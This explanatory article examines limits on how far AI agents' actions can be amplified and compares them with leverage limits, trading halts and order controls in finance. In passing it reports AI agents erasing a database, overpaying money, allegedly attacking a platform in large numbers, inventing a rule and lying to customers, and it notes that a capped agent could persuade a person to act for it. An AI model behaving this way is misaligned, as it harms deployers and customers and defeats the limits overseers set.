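# Limits on Amplification in AI Systems and Their Effect on Systemic Risk

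## What does it mean to cap how far one action can be magnified?

Amplification in an AI system is the growth of one instruction or mistake into an effect many times its size. A program that only answers questions amplifies little, because a person still has to act on each answer. A program that can pay money, send messages, change code or place trades may turn one error into thousands of actions before anyone looks at the first. Limits on amplification cap that growth, for instance by allowing the program no more than a hundred payments an hour. Banks, stock exchanges and computer networks have worked under comparable limits for decades. It is less clear whether such limits would make a whole system of interacting AI programs safer or only make individual accidents smaller.

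In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI program to handle refunds. The program reads a carrier's notice about a late truck and wrongly infers that the retailer owes $40 to each customer who bought a certain kettle in the past month. It pays all 10,000 of them, so one wrong inference costs the retailer $400,000.

The program is an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that term for systems that pursue goals, often stated by a user in ordinary language, with tools such as memory or a web browser and with much less human oversight. The retailer is the deployer, which *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines as the party that builds and runs such a system on top of a model. In a related mistake, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal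 held the airline liable, as *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts. Unlike that chatbot, which could only give out wrong information, the refund agent also moves the money.

The amplification factor is the size of an effect divided by the size of the input that caused it. Financial leverage, a firm's assets divided by its own money, is a familiar example. If one inference produces 10,000 refunds, the factor is 10,000, but if a clerk approves those refunds in batches of 500, the factor per approval is 500. The factor can therefore change greatly with the choice of units. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations of single agents and agent teams and calculated an "error amplification factor" in two ways. Dividing a team's task failure rate by a single agent's gave roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Estimating the extra computing work caused by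 coordination failures gave 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator and 17.2 for teams whose members had no contact with one another.

Blast radius is everything that one action or one compromised agent can reach. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) measures it in records, accounts, systems or dollars. If the refund tool can access two million customer accounts, its blast radius is two million accounts, even on a day when it pays only 10,000 people. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, add that the most important figure is the reach under attack, because an intruder can activate permissions that normally go unused.

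The kettle refunds hurt one company. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, not just one of its parts. The term comes from finance, where, according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), it refers to the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. The refunds would start to look systemic if a thousand retailers rented the same agent, and every copy misread the same notice and drained the same payment processor in the same morning. A common shock is an event like this, which hits many agents at once because they share a model, a supplier or an input.

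### Five ways an action grows

An agent's action can grow through wide permissions, repetition, parallel copies, delegation, and the reactions of other people or machines.

An AI agent with wide permissions can cause serious damage with a single action. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports on a coding agent that erased a company's database in nine seconds. Agents' permissions appear to be widening. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,436 agent tools and 16 months of their downloads, finds a shift from tools that observe an environment to tools that modify it.

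Repetition caused the damage in the kettle example. It copies a mistake and also creates more chances for a first one. Nagaraj and Lee write the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the probability at each step. If *h* is one in a thousand, that probability is about 10% for an agent that takes 100 steps before anyone reviews its work, and 63% for one that takes 1,000.

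A deployer can also run many copies of an agent at once. California is suing OpenAI after 700 AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). In a group that large, each agent can stay under its own limit while their combined effect goes far beyond what anyone intended.

An agent delegates when it hands part of its task and its permissions to another agent. If the refund agent passes its mistaken instruction to three sub-agents, and each of those passes it to three more, the second hand-off leaves nine more agents acting on the error. A third would add 27.

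An AI system's action can be magnified by how people and other AI systems react to it. A support bot at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device. CMSWire reports that the false rule spread quickly among developers and that subscribers cancelled. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a marked error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many of the others adopted it. In chain-shaped teams, the error passed from one agent to the next. When an agent received the error from several others at once, the repeated mentions reinforced each other. Because the researchers planted the error, the experiment measures how far errors spread but not how often they arise.

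The deployer sees some of this growth much better than the rest:

| How the action grows | In the refund example | What the deployer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Wide permissions | The refund tool reaches two million accounts | Nearly everything, since the deployer grants the permissions, though dormant ones are easy to overlook |
| Repetition | The agent makes 10,000 payments | Everything, if it keeps a log of actions |
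| Parallel copies | Twenty copies share out the customer list | Its own copies, but not those that other firms run on the same model |
| Delegation | The agent gives each region to a sub-agent | Sub-agents inside its own systems, and little once another company's agent takes over |
| Reactions | Customers spread the news and others file claims | Only what comes back, such as complaints and new claims |

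The blind spots in the last three rows are also where one company's accident can spread to others. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that an estimate built from observable quantities matches the true risk of a group of agents only if those quantities include everything relevant.

### One-step multipliers and feedback loops

Permissions, repetition and copies normally multiply an action's effect once, and the growth ends there. Reactions can create a feedback loop, in which each effect causes further effects. Delegation acts as a multiplier if sub-agents do the work themselves, and as a loop if they keep delegating. The security group OWASP puts loops and chains of this kind in their own category, cascading failures. Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* quotes OWASP's explanation that this category "focuses on the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin".

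Suppose other customers hear about the kettle refunds and write in, and the agent treats the earlier payments as a precedent, so that each mistaken refund leads to an average of 0.5 more. This average, the number of further failures that one failure directly causes, is called the branching ratio. The original 10,000 refunds lead to 5,000 more, then 2,500, and so on, for a total of 10,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 20,000. With a branching ratio of 0.9, the total is 100,000. With a ratio of 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and the payments continue until the money or the customers run out.

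Nagaraj and Lee arrive at the same expression for agents that respond to one another. In their model, each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, which multiplies the group's average harm by 1 / (1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, the average doubles. Adding up the harm each agent would have done alone gives the wrong answer because the result is a fixed point, where every agent's behaviour is already a response to everyone else's.

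A limit that works well on a multiplier can work poorly on a loop. Suppose the retailer allows at most 100 refunds per inference. The one-step loss drops from 10,000 refunds to 100, and with a branching ratio of 0.5 the final total drops in the same proportion, from 20,000 to 200. If the ratio is 1.1, however, the 100 refunds lead to 110 more, then 121, and each is within the limit because it responds to a new letter. After 49 rounds, a single round exceeds the original 10,000. The limit delays the cascade, which may be valuable, but does not stop it. If the retailer also barred the agent from using past refunds as precedents, and this lowered the ratio to 0.9, the cascade would end at about 1,000 refunds.

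### Caps, circuit breakers and human approval

A cap is a limit that the deployer or a regulator sets in advance on the size, rate, number or reach of actions, and it applies whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a detailed design. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage an agent could do through it, and each agent has a budget with a fixed ceiling. The system deducts from that budget before an action runs. An agent with a ceiling of 1.0 that has used 0.8 can no longer use a resource with a score of 0.3. A sub-agent inherits what its parent has already spent, so an agent cannot get more budget by delegating.

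A circuit breaker halts or slows activity once a measured quantity crosses a threshold, as trading halts do when prices fall too far. Shavit and colleagues suggest shutting AI agents down automatically if, for example, a wave of new jobs arrives from unknown accounts. The retailer might freeze all refunds once the day's total reaches three times its usual level. A breaker interferes less with ordinary business than a tight cap does, but it needs a good measurement, and some harm has to occur before there is anything to measure. The database in Mallett's report was erased in nine seconds, which left little time to measure harm and respond. Many deployers have neither a cap nor a breaker and rely on someone noticing. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes how the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its agent after the agent falsely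 confirmed a customer's belief that the subscription price would more than double.

Human approval of each action also differs from a cap, because it relies on a person's judgement of the individual case. At 15 seconds per refund, a clerk would need almost 42 hours to check all 10,000, and would probably stop reading long before the end. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this approval fatigue. They propose blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. They treat caps as a separate layer because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together, and a reviewer who sees them one at a time will miss that. Singapore's guidance also separates the two. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI), lists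 limits on agents' autonomy and access under one heading and checkpoints for human approval under another. IMDA, the agency behind the framework, suggests that organisations set such limits at the planning stage.

None of these measures is foolproof. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent barred from an action but allowed to send email could email a person and persuade them to do it.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

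The 2023 OpenAI paper is also an early source for the language of multiplication. Shavit and colleagues called "agenticness", the degree to which a system can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision, an "impact multiplier" for AI as a field. They used the phrase when discussing benefits, and expected AI's effects to arrive sooner and be more pronounced as systems became more agentic. They did not propose to cap the multiplier, though their safety practices do include blocked actions and periodic time-outs. They warned separately about failures that hit many systems at once. In their example, a lender's loan chatbot fails 1% of the time and a few employees take over those cases. If a shared fault takes down every chatbot, the same employees face a hundred times the work and lending stops.

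The lender's case shows the difference between two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that caps make single accidents smaller. This is close to arithmetic, since with a cap of 100 refunds the kettle mistake costs $4,000 per inference instead of $400,000. But it is true only if the cap holds and harm grows with the number of actions. An agent that can erase a database needs only one action to do it, so a cap on the number of actions helps only if it is set at zero.

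The strong claim, that caps make system-wide failure less likely or less severe, does not follow from the weak claim. A thousand retailers with the same agent and the same cap would still pay out 100,000 mistaken refunds in a morning. That is a hundredth of the number without the cap, but it may or may not be few enough for the payment processor to survive. If each refund triggers more than one other on average (a branching ratio above one), starting with fewer may make little difference.

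Nagaraj and Lee reject the strong claim for an important class of cases. In their analysis, limits on blast radius work well against isolated and reversible harm but do nothing about harm that is both shared across agents and irreversible. Only prevention helps there, either by taking the dangerous action out of the agents' reach or by ending the dependence that exposes them all together. They stress that their numbers are illustrative, and the result depends a good deal on how they set up the problem. They model an irreversible catastrophe as an event of fixed size that either happens or does not, so a partial limit has nothing to reduce. In their formula for ordinary shared shocks, the loss grows with the size of the shock, so a cap that made the shock smaller would reduce the loss. They also count the complete removal of a dangerous action as prevention, though it is equally a cap of zero.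 Leaked customer data fits the fixed-size model fairly well, since one copy in the wrong hands can reach everyone, but mistaken refunds do not, because halving the payments halves the loss.

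## Did limits on financial leverage make the financial system safer?

Limits on leverage have reduced individual borrowers' losses, and the banks subject to them were in better shape after the shocks of the 2020s than after 2008. The limits' effect on the whole financial system is harder to establish. A limit can force many firms to sell the same assets at once, and much borrowing now takes place in hedge funds and other firms that the bank rules don't cover. Whether a limit protects the system or only the firm depends heavily on how regulators design it.

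### How a leverage limit can force a sale

A bank with 100 of assets and 5 of its own money (equity) has borrowed the other 95. Its leverage is 100 / 5 = 20. If the assets lose 2% of their value, they are worth 98, but the debt is still 95, so the equity shrinks to 3. Leverage has jumped to almost 33 even though the bank has bought nothing. If the bank has to return to 20, its 3 of equity can support only 60 of assets, so it must sell 38 and repay debt with the money. A bank that starts with 10 of equity loses the same 2 but has more left:

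| | Bank with 5 of equity | Bank with 10 of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage before the fall | 20 | 10 |
| Assets and equity after a 2% fall | 98 and 3 | 98 and 8 |
| Leverage after the fall | 32.7 | 12.25 |
| Assets it can hold at its old leverage | 60 | 80 |
| Forced sale | 38 | 18 |

The sale, as a share of the original assets, equals (*L* − 1) × *x*, where *L* is the leverage that the bank returns to and *x* is the fall in price, so lower leverage means a smaller sale. But neither bank would have to sell anything if it did not have to restore its leverage. Each could keep its 98 of assets and wait for prices to recover, if its lenders would wait too. Each could also raise new equity, but *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that most banks in distress sell assets instead.

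One bank's sale may hardly affect the price. But suppose many banks hold the same asset at a leverage of 20, and the price drops another 5% when each of them sells 38. Each bank now has 60 of assets and 3 of equity, so the 5% drop wipes out its equity. Selling together to get back under the limit bankrupts all the banks, though each would have survived the original 2% fall. If the same banks had started with 10 of equity, each would have sold 18 to return to a leverage of 10. In an equally deep market, that lowers the price by about 2.4% and costs each bank 1.9 of its remaining 8. They would have to sell again, but each would still have about 6 of equity.

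A leverage limit doesn't force a bank to sell assets while the bank is below it. If the limit is 20 times equity and the bank normally operates at 10 times, its assets can fall by about 5% before it reaches the limit. The gap between usual and maximum leverage can therefore matter as much as the maximum.

### Why borrowing builds up in calm periods

The economist John Geanakoplos built the first quantitative model of what he called the leverage cycle. *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, 2013), which he co-wrote, describes how the cycle starts in good times. The most optimistic investors borrow the most, earn the most and end up owning a disproportionate share of the assets. Because they think alike, prices fluctuate less, and lenders who judge risk by recent price swings let them borrow more. Bad news then hits these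 investors hardest. They would like to buy at the lower price, but they have to sell, and the assets pass to people who never wanted them much. Because these new owners now set the price, it can fall much further than the news alone would justify.

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen modelled a related loop between funding liquidity (how easily traders can borrow) and market liquidity (how easily anyone can sell without moving the price). When lenders ask for more collateral, traders can buy less, so each sale moves the price further. Lenders see the larger price swings and ask for still more collateral.

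Aymanns and colleagues put these ideas into a model with one bank that aims for a leverage target and one fund that doesn't borrow. When roughly calibrated to real data, the model produced a crash about every 10 to 15 years, each after a long calm period in which a bubble slowly grew. An earlier version produced cycles without any outside shocks. The cycle can also start without a regulator, since a bank's own risk managers can set it off by cutting leverage whenever markets look dangerous.

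That is sensible behaviour for one bank, and Aymanns and colleagues found that it can also be sensible for the system. Limits that tighten as prices become more volatile worked best when the bank was small, leverage was low and outside shocks were large. When the bank was large or leverage was high, a nearly constant limit worked better. Systemic risk also fell sharply when the bank moved towards its target leverage more slowly.

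### When a tighter rule causes more failures

Poledna and colleagues used a more detailed simulation to find out when a leverage rule adds to the danger. Ten funds borrow from a bank to buy a single asset when it is cheap. Each run lasts 50,000 steps, with a step standing for five trading days, and the researchers averaged 100 runs for every setting. In one version the bank applies a fixed maximum leverage. In another it follows Basel II, the international bank rules in force before the 2008 crisis, and the maximum falls when prices become more volatile:

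current maximum = fixed maximum × (benchmark volatility / recent volatility)

The result can never exceed the fixed maximum or drop below 1. If the fixed maximum is 15 and volatility rises to twice the benchmark, the current maximum falls to 7.5. A fund that was at the limit then has to sell half its assets, even if it has not lost anything.

When the fixed maximum was low, the most aggressive fund defaulted less often under the adjustable limit than under the fixed one. Above a maximum of about 11, it defaulted more often, because the adjustable limit tightened suddenly and forced funds that were already at their limits to sell together. A third version, in which funds had to insure their loans fully with options, also changed from safer to riskier than the fixed limit at about the same maximum.

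Poledna and colleagues compared different kinds of leverage cap. They call the fixed-maximum version "unregulated", but their results do not favour having no cap. Under the fixed maximum, defaults rose quickly as the maximum went up and levelled off at about 8, so a strict fixed cap did prevent failures. The bank's losses were also largest under the fixed maximum. At high leverage, the adjustable limit therefore led to more failed funds but smaller losses for the lender. Which of these matters more depends on whether the lender is the part of the system that must survive.

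The ten funds also share one estimate of what the asset is worth, which makes them more likely to buy and sell at the same time than funds in a real market. That assumption may describe AI agents built on the same model better than human investors.

Real funds have also sold at the same time. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) recounts Khandani and Lo's study of August 2007, when one or more large funds that picked stocks with quantitative models had to cut their borrowing. Their sales moved prices, causing losses at other funds that held similar portfolios but had no formal connection to the sellers.

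### Leverage rules in 2026

Basel III, the international standard that followed the 2008 crisis, added a leverage ratio for banks. A bank must have high-quality capital worth at least 3% of its total exposure, which limits leverage to about 33 to 1. The ratio treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, unlike the older rules, which require more capital for riskier assets. It is meant as a backstop in case banks and regulators underestimate the risk.

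US regulators have recently loosened their versions of the ratio. For the largest banking groups, they replaced a fixed buffer of 2% on top of the 3% minimum with a buffer equal to half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025). That surcharge rises with a group's size, complexity and connections to other firms, so the limit now depends partly on how much damage the group's failure would do to others. The groups' subsidiary banks now face a total requirement of no more than 4%, according to regreport.info's *Banking agencies ease leverage capital requirements for largest banks* (2025). Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026) describes a similar cut for small banks that choose simplified rules.

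| US banks covered | Old requirement | New requirement | Change in maximum leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest banking groups | 5% | 3% plus half the surcharge | From 20 to 25, if the surcharge is 2% |
| Their subsidiary banks | 6% to count as well capitalised | At most 4% | From about 17 to at least 25 |
| Small banks in the simplified scheme | 9% | 8% | From about 11 to 12.5 |

The regulators give their reasons for loosening the limits in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), which took effect on April 1, 2026. When the leverage ratio is the limit a bank runs into, the bank can swap a safe asset for a risky one without needing more capital. The cap then holds down the amount of lending but encourages riskier lending. The regulators also worried that large banks would trade less in US government bonds, a market on which much of the financial system relies in a crisis.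 However, looser limits leave banks with less capital to absorb losses, and the higher a bank's leverage, the more assets it has to sell after a given loss.

Some features of the US rules make a sudden rush to sell less likely. A large banking group that uses up part of its buffer faces growing restrictions on dividends and some bonuses, which keeps money in the bank without requiring it to sell assets. A small bank that falls below its requirement now has four quarters to recover, up from two. In the model by Aymanns and colleagues, slower adjustment of this kind reduced systemic risk most clearly.

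For investors who borrow against securities, the limit is a margin requirement, or haircut, which is the share of the purchase they must fund themselves. Maximum leverage is 1 divided by the haircut, so a haircut of 10% allows leverage of 10 and a haircut of 50% allows 2. McKenzie's *Demystifying financial leverage* gives the example of an investor who puts up $1,000, borrows another $1,000 and buys 20 shares at $100. If the price drops to $80, the shares are worth $1,600 and the investor's stake falls to $600. The broker can then make a margin call, which requires the investor to add money or reduce the position. Selling $400 of shares and repaying that much debt brings leverage back to 2. This is a smaller version of the bank's forced sale, with the broker enforcing the limit.

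Hedge funds and other nonbanks have no common international leverage limit. In July 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national regulators, made nine recommendations on leverage in these firms. *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (FSB, 2025) calls on authorities to monitor nonbank borrowing and choose their own measures, which may target specific activities, types of firm or concentrated positions, but it sets no maximum. FSB decisions are not binding (FSB, *Enhancing the Resilience of Nonbank Financial Intermediation*, 2025). At the launch of the recommendations, FSB chair Andrew Bailey said in a speech that earlier nonbank reforms "mean little if jurisdictions do not implement them" (FSB, 2025).

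### What a cap did for small traders

The cleanest evidence that a leverage cap works comes from people who trade currencies from home. In October 2010 a US regulator capped leverage for these traders in the US at 50 to 1 on major currency pairs and 20 to 1 on others, while European brokers could still offer more. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) compared 1,193 US traders with 1,479 European ones from May 2010 to April 2011. The two groups had similar experience and habits, and their trading had moved together before the cap, so the Europeans give a fair idea of what would have happened without it.

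Relative to the Europeans, US traders cut their monthly volume by 23%. Those who used the most leverage had been losing an average of 44% a month, and the cap improved their returns by 18 percentage points, which removed about 40% of their losses. Most of the gain came from trading less and so paying less to brokers, and their choice of trades did not improve. The regulator had publicly proposed a cap of 10 nine months before a cap took effect, but neither volume nor returns changed noticeably in the meantime.

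The cap reduced the brokers' spare capital by about 25% relative to similar firms that did not serve these traders. Heimer and Simsek suspect that it also sped up the market's concentration, from almost 25 brokers in 2010 to only four when they wrote. The rule did not lead the remaining brokers to charge wider spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices).

This is good evidence for the weak claim, that caps make individual losses smaller, but it cannot settle the strong one. Small traders make up too little of the currency market to move exchange rates, so their forced sales could not have started a spiral. Heimer and Simsek regard that as an advantage because it let them measure the effect on traders without price changes interfering.

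### Safer banks and more borrowing elsewhere

There is no control group for the financial system as a whole. In her speech *This time is different?*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability lists six big shocks in six years, including a pandemic, an energy shock and the failure of several overseas banks (Breeden, 2026). She says the system has largely absorbed these shocks rather than amplified them, and gives much of the credit to banks' larger reserves of capital and cash.

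That partly supports the strong claim. The leverage ratio arrived together with stricter risk-based capital rules, cash requirements and plans for closing failed banks, so nobody can say how much it contributed on its own. Governments also borrowed heavily to support households and businesses through the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which protected banks from losses that their capital would otherwise have covered.

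One of the six shocks was a leverage spiral. In 2022 UK government bond prices fell sharply, and funds that used borrowed money to hold the bonds for pension schemes had to sell as prices fell. Regulators then made these funds more resilient, and Breeden reports that they have held up through the recent volatility. This is roughly what the arithmetic predicts for borrowers that have more room before they are forced to sell.

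Meanwhile, hedge funds' net borrowing against UK government bonds reached its highest level in early 2026 since records began in 2017, and a fairly small number of firms with similar strategies accounted for much of it. In a stress exercise run by the Bank of England, banks often cut their lending by more than their borrowers had expected. The Bank has proposed minimum haircuts for some of these loans but plans no full update until early 2027. Nonbanks now hold around half of financial assets, both in the UK and worldwide. It is unclear how much of the shift to nonbanks was caused by the bank rules, but the rules did not prevent leverage from building up outside the banks.

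### Several lenders and one borrower

Limits can also fail when each lender sees only its own part of a borrower's position. Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, collapsed in March 2021. It had bet heavily on a handful of stocks through swaps, contracts in which a bank typically holds the shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client. It had swaps with several banks at once, and none of them saw its total position. When some of the stocks fell, Archegos could not meet its margin calls, and the banks sold the same shares at the same time. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. The default was one of the events behind the FSB's recommendations, according to iason's *FSB Publishes Recommendations to Address Financial Stability Risks Created by Leverage*.

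An invented example shows why limits set by each lender were not enough. Five banks each finance a position worth 10 in the same stock for one client and ask for a margin of 10%. The client's leverage is 10 at each bank and 10 overall, so every bank has the ratio right. Each bank estimates that selling its position would lower the price by 3%, well within its margin. But if the client defaults, all five banks sell, and if the effect is proportional, the price falls by 15%, which is more than the margin covers. The banks needed to know the client's total holding of the stock, which they could not work out from the leverage ratio at any one bank. The FSB recommends that authorities review what leveraged firms disclose to their lenders and consider measures against concentration. The same problem arises when one company's AI agents work through several providers, each of which sees only part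 of the agents' activity.

A more recent collapse was that of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invested in AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2024. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reported that its assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion within weeks in July 2026, after it had reportedly used leverage of up to 400%. If that means it held assets worth four times its own money, a 25% fall across the portfolio would have wiped out that money. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

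Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reported that chip and data-centre stocks owned by Aschenbrenner's fund had dropped while its bets against software companies also lost money. Several banks, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, were working with the fund on margin requirements. A cap on the size of each position does not account for the risk that several positions lose money at once. But these losses do not prove that such caps fail. Proving that would require a record of the fund's internal limits and of whether it kept to them.

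Aldridge and Krawciw use the fund as a case study for governing AI in finance, although they class it as discretionary, meaning that people made the investment decisions. The fund sold its leveraged stocks at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. In the model by Aymanns and colleagues, the fund without debt is also a buyer that does not have to sell at the same time as others, and its buying steadies prices.

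### AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital

A leverage limit restricts how much a bank can hold and ensures that the owners' money is available to absorb losses. A cap on an AI agent restricts the agent but provides nothing to absorb losses. Nagaraj and Lee, who model much of their analysis on bank regulation, argue that nothing can serve as capital for agents.

Capital works because it is measured in the same unit as the losses it covers, so a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss on any loan. An AI agent might leak customer records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation in a single session, and there is no agreed way to measure these harms in a common unit. Companies do put a price on data leaks when they buy insurance or settle lawsuits, but Nagaraj and Lee would reply that any fixed price depends on an unstated value judgement.

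The safeguards for agents also cannot replace one another the way dollars can. Nagaraj and Lee list human review, ways to undo actions, narrow permissions, rate limits and emergency shutdown. Extra reviewers do not make a deleted file recoverable, and a shutdown switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A regulator therefore cannot add up the safeguards and compare the total with a required minimum, the way it can with a bank's capital.

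Their remaining objection is that some harm is irreversible, so no reserve can make up for it afterwards. This is convincing for a leaked database, but less so for another of their examples, a payment that nobody can recall. Banks often never recover the money from a bad loan either, but their capital still covers the loss. A reserve can make up for irreversible harm if money can compensate the people who were harmed. A cash reserve would therefore work for the retailer with the mistaken kettle refunds, much as capital does for a bank, but not for a hospital whose agent publishes patient records.

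The comparison with leverage limits still holds for the size of the exposure. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share they would lose and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee's version for agents replaces these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius. A cap on an agent's reach therefore resembles a limit on how much a bank may lend to one customer. The cap reduces the loss but provides no money to cover it, so a deployer that has no reserve and cannot undo the harm needs a lower cap than the banking comparison suggests.

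The spiral of forced sales applies only partly to AI agents. When prices fall, a bank's leverage rises automatically because the loss reduces the equity on which the limit depends. A cap of 100 refunds an hour does not tighten when the agent makes mistakes, and an agent that reaches the cap stops without having to sell anything. But the spiral applies in full to AI agents that trade with borrowed money, whatever other limits their owners set.

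A similar spiral could arise among other agents if their caps depended on a shared warning signal. Suppose a provider halves the budget of every agent on its platform whenever its monitoring system reports unusual activity. Thousands of companies would find jobs half finished at the same moment, and their staff or backup systems would have to handle the whole backlog. If the simulation by Poledna and colleagues is a guide, this would do most harm when agents routinely work close to their caps. Leaving spare room under the caps would help. Tightening them in stages would also help, unless the threat is an attack that has to be stopped immediately.

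The growth of leverage in hedge funds suggests that caps on only the largest AI providers could send the riskiest work to smaller providers, or to models that companies run on their own machines, where regulators would know less about it.

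## Do trading halts and order limits stop a machine-driven collapse?

Leverage limits restrict how much a trader can hold. Brokers and exchanges also restrict what a trader's machines can do from second to second, and exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. These order limits and halts work well against one firm's faulty program and against price gaps that last a few minutes, provided they are connected properly. They have done much less when many investors wanted to sell for the same reason, and a badly designed halt in China in 2016 probably made prices fall faster.

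### Three layers of control

Brokers apply the first layer of limits before an order reaches an exchange. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires this under its market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC's enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates.

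Exchanges apply the second layer to individual shares. In the US, a large company's shares can normally trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can sell below $95. If the lowest asking price stays at the bottom of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so the rule stops sudden drops but not slow ones. Once the average falls to $96, for example, the share can trade as low as $91.20.

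The third layer covers the whole US stock market. If the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies.

Order checks are caps, and a market-wide halt is a circuit breaker. A price band combines the two, because it immediately blocks trades at extreme prices and pauses trading only if the pressure toward those prices lasts.

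### Knight Capital's missing limit

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, an amplification factor of almost 19,000 trades per order. Within 45 minutes, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or over $2 million per customer order.

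The fault was in a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the program, Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the old function still worked.

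In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for an old function, Power Peg, but a technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers. When customer orders reached that server, the switch turned on Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that Knight had already filled.

Knight had a limit that could have stopped this. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a position limit of $2 million, but nobody had linked that limit to the system that sent the orders. If the positions built up at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight's monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

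The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have measured the amplification directly, since the router turned 212 incoming orders into millions. Knight did limit how far an order's price could stray from the market, but the limit did not cover these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

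Human oversight did not make up for the missing limit. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, and nobody acted on them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too.

The accident hurt Knight far more than it hurt the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. A market-wide halt would not have helped, because Knight was buying and selling in similar amounts and the index therefore had little reason to move. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm had earlier reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied,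 but it had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London made a mistake that was much larger on paper and cost about a tenth as much. On May 2, 2022, the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the field for the number of index units. The result was an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the order through the bank's systems:

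| What happened to the order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stopped it | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm rejected it immediately | $7 billion |
| The algorithm suspended it during the sale | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it | About $25 billion |
| Citigroup sold it on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

The controls and the trader stopped 99.7% of the order. The rest was still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell, and Citigroup lost $48 million. As the sale began, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

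A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override. Citigroup's London desk had a hard block of $2 billion on each company's shares but none on the basket as a whole, although the bank's New York desk had had one since 2013. The basket averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so a large part of it got through without exceeding any individual limit. Citigroup later cut the limit for each company to $250 million, but only a limit on the total would reliably catch a mistake spread over hundreds of items. Similarly, an AI agent that makes many small payments needs a limit on its total spending.

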